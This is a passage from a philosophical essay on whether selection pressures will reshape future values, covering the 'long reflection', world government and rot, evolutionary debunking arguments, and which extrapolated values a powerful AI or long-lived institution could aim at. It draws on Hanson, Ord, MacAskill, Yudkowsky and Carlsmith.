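So exact copying could make Assadi's three ways out of an evolutionary future last much longer, but it is not a fourth way out. A world government with no rivals could check its AIs as slowly as it liked. Two countries could give the same treaty to all their military AIs, if each could verify what the other had done. A civilisation safe behind its defences could keep its values for as long as the defences held.

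### Would a world without competition decay?

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson objects that a strong government could stop evolution only until our descendants met aliens who had gone on competing. He also fears that a civilisation clinging to its old values in a changing universe would slowly get worse at everything, which he calls "rot".

Hanson gathered evidence for this in *Will World Government Rot?*. Large software systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that were once separate come to depend on each other. Engineers can tidy them up for a while, but usually end up starting again from scratch. Legal systems also get more tangled, and the emperor Justinian had to simplify Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Hanson also pointed to concentrated industries and fallen empires, as he did again when he wrote about cultural drift. He later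 added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

These examples don't all support Hanson equally well. He notes that a firm's risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, so old firms may only be slow, and slowness is a serious problem mainly for firms with rivals. Software decays largely because hardware and customers keep changing, and both would change less once there was little left to invent. Most empires had neighbours who could exploit a long period of weakness. A world government would have none, so it could survive incompetence that would have destroyed Rome.

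One reader of Hanson's post suggested that centralised systems last when their parts can fail separately. A world government might then do best to handle planet-wide dangers and basic rights and leave almost everything else to local communities. This would probably reduce decay, but communities that run their own affairs will also differ in how many children they have and how many converts they win, so giving them more freedom brings back more selection.

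The point about aliens is hard to answer, because no government on Earth can regulate them. MacAskill guesses that if intelligent life from Earth died out, aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. If they're coming anyway, stopping evolution would only delay it, though possibly for a very long time. Their arrival would matter less if stars are easy to defend.

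### What ten thousand years of thinking would require

Supporters of a long reflection have suggested that it would need a lot of time. The Global Priorities Institute, which MichaelA quotes, spoke of perhaps tens of thousands of years, possibly with the help of improved minds. Others have proposed up to a million years.

Selection can change a population greatly in ten thousand years. A group whose yearly growth rate is one percentage point higher than everyone else's would go from 1% of the population to a majority in less than 500 years. For the group to remain a minority for all ten thousand years, its lead would have to stay below about 0.046 percentage points. Preventing wars wouldn't be enough, because differences in birth rates alone could change who was doing the reflecting.

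The reflectors could try to keep a group's influence from growing with its numbers. If the island's spenders and savers fixed their shares of the council's votes at the start, the 900 spender households would still have 90% of the votes after ten generations. By then there would be about 5,770 saver households, and each spender household would have as much voting power as about 58 of them. The savers probably wouldn't accept this for long unless someone forced them to.

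MacAskill discussed some of these problems in *What We Owe the Future*. He wanted many different cultures, fairly free migration between them, and safeguards against any one culture growing strong enough to dominate the rest. Migration would provide evidence about which societies were good to live in. He suggested that international laws might have to stop any country from becoming too populous.

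*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay that looks for what could go wrong with the plan, argues that these conditions conflict. A country pleasant enough to reach its population limit has to turn people away, so migration no longer shows how attractive it is. A country might also attract newcomers by having no children to pay for, while relying on its neighbours to raise the next generation. And if a population grows through births, it is unclear how anyone could enforce the limit without doing something terrible.

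The essay's main concern is that people would reason worse if they had nothing to compete over. Misunderstanding the world puts people at a disadvantage in war and trade. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe, or because they make believers look good and doubters look wicked. If the economy also stopped growing, one person could get richer only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight for a larger share.

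This seems plausible, though the evidence is thin. The essay compares universities unfavourably with private firms, but firms get feedback on whether a product sells, and philosophers would have no comparable way to learn whether they were right about the good life. It replies that practical work trains habits of careful thought that philosophers can adopt, and so recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle other galaxies. But that would allow the race between settlers that Hanson described in 1998, and the settlers' values might change beyond recognition before the philosophers reached any conclusions.

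### Ordinary choices add up

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, makes a more basic objection. Supporters want humanity to avoid irreversible steps while it thinks. He replies that irreversible change is common and mostly comes from small choices that many people make in the same direction. For example, the world's cities were rebuilt around cars without anyone voting for it. One family bought a car and moved further out, then others did, and shops and employers followed. After a few decades, going back would have meant moving millions of homes.

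To prevent this sort of change for centuries, somebody would have to supervise ordinary life, not just a few laboratories and missile silos. Hanson thinks this would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does, enough to deserve the name "world government". In terms of Assadi's model, he is saying that a treaty wouldn't be enough.

He also doubts that such a regime would end. People who grew up in a static world of philosophical discussion would come to think of it as normal, and many would think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Suppose twenty regions each have a veto and vote once a century. If each votes to move on with 90% probability, independently of the others, they will all agree in about one century out of eight. If the probability falls to 50%, that drops to about one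 century in a million. So a moderate shift towards liking things as they are could make a temporary arrangement effectively permanent.

### Blocking only the largest steps

Commenting on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord called Hanson's target a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill wanted to ban all new technologies and choices. They would delay only radical ones, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could adopt each of these before the reflection ended, once they had judged the risk to be low or found a safer version. Ord doesn't want a formal structure either. He points out that moral philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one, and thinks an official process might be more likely to get stuck.

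This answers much of Hanson's complaint, since people could go on rebuilding their cities and changing their minds about marriage. But they could also go on having different numbers of children, so selection on values would continue. A reflection this relaxed would prevent sudden changes but not slow ones, which can add up over ten thousand years. Ord might reply that people would notice a group growing and have centuries to decide what to do about it, but their options would still be limiting births or rationing votes.

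Even a short list of banned steps could be hard to enforce. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement of space, partly because a country that seized the solar system's resources might get a billion times more energy than reaches Earth, and could dominate everyone without going to war. A ban would barely affect most people's lives, but it could be easy to break. By MacAskill's estimate, sending small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to every other galaxy within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. If 1,000 organisations could eventually launch a probe, and each had a one in a million chance of launching one in any given year, the chance that none would do so in 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Enforcing the ban would require very close monitoring, or some way of catching a probe after launch.

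Bans are also harder to keep when breaking them helps people immediately. Governments might agree to leave distant galaxies alone, since nobody alive would benefit much from going. It is hard to believe they would pay for Alzheimer's research and then forbid anyone to live past 120 for the next thousand years. CFCs were comparatively easy to ban because manufacturers had substitutes and few people cared about the chemicals themselves.

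Supporters can also accept many of these drawbacks and argue that the alternative is worse. If uncontrolled competition would remove most of what people value, a dull and bossy world government might be preferable, even at some risk that it never ended. They can add that most humans have lived in societies where little changed in a lifetime, so a slow world needn't be a miserable one, though those societies still competed with their neighbours. Hanson would prefer an unregulated future of digital minds to a reflection that lasts forever, because he sees a great deal to value in that future. This part of the dispute is therefore about what is worth preserving, which no study of governments could settle.

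Ord and Wei Dai agree that humanity should wait before it builds superintelligence, but they disagree about when it would be safe enough to take its time. Ord wants people to deal with the current dangers first. He has calculated that they could then reflect for up to millions of years before the delay lost them an appreciable part of the future. Dai thinks human flaws are themselves among the dangers. People are overconfident, easy to manipulate and keen on status, so they might end the reflection early because they wrongly believed they were ready, or drift into a set of ideas they couldn't get out of. On his view, humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected these flaws, so for most of the time this takes, it would have to control competition while it was still bad at doing so. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

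## Whether selection-driven change undermines extrapolated values as a target

Suppose nobody manages to control competition, and our distant descendants hold whatever values selection has left them with. Supporters of extrapolated values would still want to aim at what people would hold if they knew more and reasoned better. A critic could reply that this aim no longer makes sense:

1. In the long run, values will change mainly through selection, and reasoning will make little difference.
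2. The right values to aim at are the ones that our values are heading towards.
3. So the values people would reach by reflection are not a special target. They are one of many places where values could go, and values are not going there.

The first premise is Hanson's forecast, but the rest of the argument is not his. In a debate that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson asked Katja Grace whether human values could change to any degree over time, and left what to do about it for later. The evidence about past changes in values doesn't settle whether his forecast is right. Even if it is, the conclusion also depends on the second premise, which is hard to defend.

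### Forecasts and idealisations

A forecast of values predicts what people will care about, whereas extrapolated values are what certain people would endorse under stated conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts, even if those conditions never come about. Similarly, a doctor who asks what an unconscious patient would want is asking what the patient would choose if conscious, not what the patient will do next.

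On the island, the savers' growing numbers did not affect what the original spenders would have endorsed after long thought. If a plague had killed every saver in the second generation, it would have completely changed the forecast, but not what the spenders would have endorsed.

The second premise may seem plausible because supporters of extrapolation sometimes write as if they were predicting the future. Yudkowsky wanted to know now which ordinary practices will one day seem like crimes, and his candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. He also thought humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years. This sounds like a forecast of moral progress, which would fail if selection caused most future change.

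But Yudkowsky's test was whether people would regret their own choices once they understood more. If the savers' descendants are disgusted by the spenders' feasts, no spender has regretted anything, because the spenders have died and people with different feelings have replaced them.

Our descendants' greater knowledge is a good reason to defer to their beliefs, but it supports the premise only if that knowledge is what changes their values. If people in 2300 give up fish because they have discovered that fish suffer terribly, people today have a reason to give it up too, but they have no such reason if the change happens because families who ate fish had fewer children. The first premise therefore counts against the second, because the more confident we are that selection will cause the change, the less reason we have to treat our descendants' values as a guide.

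The numbered argument therefore fails. But selection has already shaped the people who would reflect, and it could also act on the ideas they discuss. Either effect could change the result of idealised reflection, even if actual history is irrelevant.

### Values with a suspicious origin

Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the premises that natural selection shaped some or all of our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and conclude that those values are unjustified. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that they were once slipped a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species does grow wild there, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it.

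Dale and Saad summarise an influential version of the argument that the philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. Selection had a large influence on what people value, and there is no reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce. For example, parents who feel a strong duty to their children will tend to leave more descendants than parents who don't, whether or not any such duty exists. Our values are therefore very unlikely to match independent moral truths.

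Reflection can't simply correct for selection's influence on values, because selection also shaped the minds people reflect with. Suppose someone gives up one moral intuition because it conflicts with three others. Her values are now more consistent, but if selection produced all four intuitions, her values may be no closer to the truth. Selection may also have shaped her feeling that values ought to be consistent.

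Street's argument is a serious problem for Ord's hope that people can find a true answer about which future is best through reflection. It is less of a problem for his fallback, that people's values would converge under ideal reflection, because the origin of those values can't show that they wouldn't converge.

Street herself concluded that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On her view, called constructivism, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual values. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. The history of table manners doesn't show that everyone is mistaken about which fork to use, because people's attitudes determine which fork is correct.

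People who reflect can also use debunking arguments. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief if they had full information, including how it evolved. Similarly, a saver who feels sick when she sees someone eating seed corn might learn that this disgust spread because it kept families alive through droughts. She might then get over the disgust but still care about her great-grandchildren. Philosophers have tried in this way to debunk values such as egoism, the desire for retribution and the tendency to favour our own species, and anyone persuaded by such an argument has changed their mind by reflection.

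This reply works only if some values can still be trusted, since otherwise nobody has anything to judge with. Dale and Saad point out that even a decision to follow "whatever moral theory is true" depends on a moral judgment, which a sufficiently ambitious debunking argument would also undermine. The debunker has a similar problem, because the argument's reasoning also comes from an evolved brain. But selection rewarded accuracy about many facts. An ancestor who saw two lions go into a thicket and only one come out was safer if she could infer that one was still inside. Nothing comparable tested whether she was right about what mattered. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark about AI that reality "hits back" when a belief is wrong but does not correct goals in the same way.

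So people have better grounds to trust reflection about facts and means than about ends. This may be enough for those who only want to know what they would endorse without their factual mistakes.

Hanson draws a more drastic conclusion from the origins of values. "Your mind is full of crap," he told the philosopher Agnes Callard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, meaning that people hastily and carelessly acquired much of what they live by. In his post *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he asks which of their formative influences people should embrace and which they should reject as random errors. They could embrace all of them, including choices they would have made differently if the question had been worded differently. Or they could see themselves mainly as a product of selection on genes and culture. Their core value would then be to keep succeeding under that selection,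 and anything about them that didn't help would be an error. Hanson can't find a principled stopping point between these extremes, and he leans towards the second.

One principled stopping point would be the values you would still hold after learning how you came by them. This won't give everyone the same result, but Hanson didn't ask for that. It is also odd to treat the cause of a person's values as their real goal. If a couple have a daughter because they need help on the farm, and she becomes a nurse instead, she isn't mistaken about what she wants.

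### Who wins the discussion

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people who "had grown up farther together", rather than people who made every decision alone, because he hoped to capture the social forces that make people nicer. But once the simulated people talk to each other, some ideas will spread faster than others, possibly for bad reasons.

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated people hold the view with the better arguments, and the other 100 hold a slightly catchier view. In each round, everyone listens to one random person. Someone who hears the opposing view has a 10% chance of switching if it is the better-argued one and a 12% chance if it is the catchier one. The catchier view will reach about 45% of people after 100 rounds and 98% after 300. More time for discussion makes the outcome worse because the small advantage in persuasiveness adds up.

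If the simulated people had simulated children, savers could also outbreed spenders inside the procedure, as they did on the island. Yudkowsky starts from the billions of people alive now, which prevents this as long as nobody adds newcomers to the count.

Yudkowsky doesn't propose a simple majority vote. Under his proposal, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. This protects minorities who care a great deal about something, but it also rewards conviction, so a sect that has kept its children for centuries by teaching them never to doubt would have more influence than its size alone would give it. Later in the same essay, he decided that such rules should not be part of the initial procedure, though people might adopt them afterwards. Choosing different rules doesn't remove the influence of selection. Dale and Saad note that evolution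 may have favoured certain beliefs about fairness because they helped people cooperate, which could affect which procedures people think are fair.

The best reply is that a simulation, unlike history, can be rerun. Suppose a woman hears about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless she diverts it to a track where it will kill one. She says she would divert it. Then she hears a second story, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a bridge, and she decides that she has to push him to be consistent. If she had heard the bridge story first, she might have refused to push him and then, for consistency, refused to divert the tram. A simulation could present the stories in both orders, swap the speakers, or restate the catchy arguments in dull prose. If a view wins only under some of these arrangements, its success probably had little to do with merit.

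Yudkowsky's proposal allows this kind of check. He calls unpredictability in what people would end up wanting "spread", and he would leave options open where the spread is large. He also wants to count only the parts of people's personalities that they would want counted. If people who converted to the catchy view would be embarrassed to learn why it won, the procedure could ignore their conversion.

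But repeating the discussion only exposes the effects of luck. If a coin toss decided which of two views won, all the discussions in a set of ten would end the same way in about one set out of 512. If everyone has the same weakness for flattery, all ten will end the same way every time. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fair hearing before the first discussion begins. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, or all to roughly the same one.

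Living people in a long reflection can't start again, but they could split into separate communities and compare conclusions later. This would reveal some accidents of history if the communities didn't influence each other too much, though it too would have trouble revealing weaknesses that everyone shares.

### Reflection begun in 1000, 2026 or 3000

The phrase "what people would want on reflection" also doesn't specify when those people live. Even with unlimited time and information, the people alive in 1000, 2026 and 3000 would start reflecting from different values. Most people in 1000 took kings and lords for granted. By 3000, selection may have changed the starting point even more. If 1% of people hold a value in 2026, and their number grows one percentage point faster per year than everyone else's, nearly everyone could hold that value by then.

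Reflection would remove some of these differences. A villager in 1000 might have supported trial by hot iron because he thought God would heal an innocent man's hand. If he learned that burns heal no faster for the innocent than for the guilty, he would have no reason to support it. Many of the customs that seem strangest to us depended on factual mistakes like this one, so people from different centuries might agree about more than we expect.

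It is much less clear that they would agree about everything. Carlsmith describes the idea that humans would converge on reflection as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He finds reasons for doubt even among people who live at the same time and think in similar ways. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky thinks would make the future worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most ordinary decisions, but if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

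Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stations and then end up in towns far apart. Similarly, the formulas y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same answers when x is 1, 2 or 3, but when x is 100, the first gives 100 and the second gives 941,194. If familiar moral cases are like the first three numbers, people can agree about all of them and still want very different things for a galaxy.

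If there is no convergence, supporters can say that the choice of date isn't arbitrary for the people who have to choose, because people in 1000 have no decisions left to make and the people of 3000 don't exist yet. Someone who writes a will uses her own wishes, not her grandmother's or her granddaughter's. Yudkowsky likewise considers the wishes of people alive now, and thinks at least some of the key decisions about the future are rightfully theirs, though later generations should be free to rethink them.

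A bishop in the year 1000 could have given the same justification for using his own generation's values. The reply is still consistent, just as two parents don't contradict each other when each gives priority to their own children. But without convergence, extrapolated values are only what some particular people would endorse, so not every generation has to accept them. Ord's hope for a final answer would then have to rest on moral truth, which Street's argument makes difficult, or on a compromise between generations, most of which can't take part.

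We shouldn't exaggerate the importance of the exact date, however. Starting the reflection next Tuesday would be fine, though starting it in 3000 might not be. Carlsmith points out that if even a tiny difference in values ruins the future, nobody can trust themselves after reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion, and the only safe ruler of the universe is one person at one particular moment. He doesn't accept this absurd conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do much better with great power than an AI that only wanted paperclips.

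### What Aristotle would endorse

Hanson argues against trying to control what later people value. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, so perhaps we should leave our descendants alone too. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that our gladness proves nothing, because almost anyone will be glad that the process that created them didn't create people with different values instead. If we accidentally produced a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

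Carlsmith thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more Greek. The traditional answer is that they would. If we could explain to Aristotle why nobody is by nature another person's property, he would come to agree. So preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

There is some reason to think Aristotle would come to accept abolition. He knew that other Greeks considered slavery unjust, but he defended it anyway, partly by claiming that some people lack the ability to deliberate and are better off with a master. That is largely a factual claim, and he would find it hard to ignore two thousand years of evidence about what freed slaves and their descendants have done. He might be harder to win over on other subjects, so abolition could pass the test while another change that modern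 people are equally proud of fails it.

Hanson can't give the traditional answer so easily, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful reflection. Carlsmith points out that Hanson then seems to advise us to follow the Greeks' example and accept a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it. If we care whether the future is good, Hanson's facts are a reason to try to control it more.

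This would not have to mean fixing today's opinions forever, since Carlsmith wants to leave room for any moral progress that people would endorse on reflection. He also doesn't think that influencing who comes to exist is the same as brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you push the boulder towards another button that creates Bill, who believes in following moral rules, you haven't altered Sally's mind, because she never existed.

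Carlsmith is still uneasy about that kind of control, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be. If persuasion played a substantial part in changes such as abolition, the case for control is weaker, because people who protect free argument can expect that they would endorse at least some later changes. The case also depends on control being possible without unacceptable downsides, which Hanson denies.

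The Aristotle test also can't convince someone who doesn't think reflection has special authority, because it already assumes that what Aristotle would endorse on reflection matters more than what he actually believed. It shows how people who accept extrapolated values as a target should respond to Hanson's forecast, but gives no independent reason to accept that target.

### Values admitted to be arbitrary

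People can also defend their values without claiming that reflection supports them. Alexander does this in *Book Review*, about Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He is infuriated by people who approve in advance of any change in values the future may bring. They reason that because their ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism, they would be wrong to oppose whatever comes next. Alexander thinks they can say this only because they imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about an otherwise ordinary society of starships and aliens where rape was legal and people saw opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the writer for even imagining it.

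Hanson's book describes a future that such people might dislike, in which digital workers spend nearly all their time working and enjoy it. Alexander admits that utilitarians would find it hard to object to people who work eighteen hours a day and are really happy because they were selected to like it. He suggests instead admitting that his values are "provincial and arbitrary" and defending them, whatever it takes, because they are his.

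Debunking arguments have little effect on someone who takes this position, because he already accepts their conclusion. A reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* similarly argued that a person can accept that their values are an accident of biology, time and place and still apply them to the distant future without contradiction. But Hanson's contented workers could say the same about their own values. The defence also protects values that Alexander might give up after an hour's thought. Supporters of extrapolation would want him to find out which of his arbitrary values he would still hold after thinking about them, and then defend those.

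In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how human the workers would be. He argued that people who take breaks work better, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form useful relationships, so competition would preserve these things, at least for a while. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays despite having a demanding full-time job, was the sort of person employers in this future would want to copy. But Hanson offered no assurances about the long term, and he didn't say why it would be wrong to defend arbitrary values.

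He bases his answer on his prediction about evolved descendants. People may be content to pursue their current values with the resources they have. But if those values don't help them reproduce, people like them will make up a shrinking share of the population, and future generations won't act as these people would have wanted.

This is another forecast, but it matters in practice to anyone whose values concern the distant future. If Alexander wants people to be falling in love in a thousand years, some people who care about love must survive until then. If they start as half the population and grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, they will almost vanish by then, as the art lovers did. If the difference is only a tenth of a point, they will still be about 27% of the population. So even someone who doesn't care about fitness has good reason to look for ways of living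 by his values that reduce fitness less.

He could also be less particular about what has to survive. The blog post *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) concludes from Hanson's discussion that the more criteria people have for what to preserve, the less they should expect to succeed. If a person wants ten features of human life to last, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all ten last is about 11%, compared with about 51% for three features. The post argues that people often mistake means for ends. For example, somebody who thinks she wants prestige for its own sake may really want safety or influence, and could let prestige go without losing anything important. But if she values friendship for its own sake, being easier to satisfy without it is no reason to stop caring about it.

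### Four targets applied to one case

We can compare the remaining options on a single case. Suppose that 90% of the world's people belong to a culture that looks after old people who are too frail to work, and the other 10% belong to a culture that doesn't and feels no guilt about it. Care is expensive, so the first culture's population grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than the second's. The first culture will lose its majority after about 440 years and make up 6% of the population after a thousand. Today's people have to choose a target for a powerful AI, or for institutions meant to last a thousand years.

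| Target | What happens to care | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What people alive now would endorse | It probably continues, perhaps in a different form | Hardly anyone may want it in a thousand years |
| What people of all generations would endorse | It depends on how many generations count | Today's choice affects who the later people are |
| The same as the first, but with long-run adaptiveness as a constraint | A cheaper version continues | Somebody has to decide how long "long-run" is |
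| Long-run adaptiveness itself | It continues only if it helps the culture grow | The winners might have nothing we value |

If only present people count, reflection would start from a large majority who favour care. They might change the details, for instance if they learned that many frail people would rather have company than another operation. Later generations would have no say unless present people, on reflection, wanted to give them one. Many probably would, since most people don't want to bind their grandchildren to every opinion they hold.

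If later generations are included from the start, which seems fairer, the result depends on where the count stops. If the total population stays constant, carers will be about 45% of the people who live in the next thousand years and about 23% over the next two thousand. So even if nobody ever changed their mind, the target could turn against care because the count covered a longer period. The choice of target would also affect which people came to exist. If the AI protected the carers, more of the later people would be carers and would approve of the protection, whereas if it didn't, most later people would approve of that instead. Yudkowsky encountered a version of this circularity and was still working on how to keep it from going on forever.

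Those who treat adaptiveness as a constraint would look for the arrangement that is best by people's extrapolated values among those that can survive competition. Perhaps machines could do most of the heavy work, so that care reduced growth by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5. Carers would then still be about 85% of the population after a thousand years, but they would lose their majority after about 4,400 years. A constraint that never allowed any loss would rule out nearly everything that people do for its own sake. A constraint with a time limit is more sensible, especially if competition might end or values might become easier to copy exactly.

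The requirement that values be able to survive selection may not need to be a separate constraint. People who knew more would know about selection, and if they wanted care to last, they would choose a form of it that could. The constraint makes a difference mainly where people would knowingly accept decline, as when a culture would rather look after its old people properly for 400 years than badly for 4,000. Anyone who wanted to rule out that choice would need a reason why lasting longer matters more than what lasts. Faggella interviewed Hanson about what should come after humanity in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, whose title makes adaptiveness a requirement. Most people who care about the future could accept it as one requirement among several.

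Evolutionary success is much harder to accept as the only goal. If it were, people would care for their grandparents only as long as, say, grandparents who expected care looked after more grandchildren, and they would stop once machines could babysit. A reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* imagined a more extreme choice between two futures. In one, our descendants have become mindless mouse-like animals, and friendly aliens carry them all over the galaxy and never let them die out. In the other, our descendants are intelligent, but the aliens confine them to Earth. The mice are far more successful in evolutionary terms, but the reader expected Hanson to choose the intelligent descendants, as most people surely would.

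Hanson doesn't seem to want cultures to be adaptive regardless of their values. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* points out that he sounds more worried about alien values when he discusses the possibility that the Amish and Orthodox Jews will inherit the world. If his only goal were for adaptive cultures to win, he would have no reason to care which ones did.
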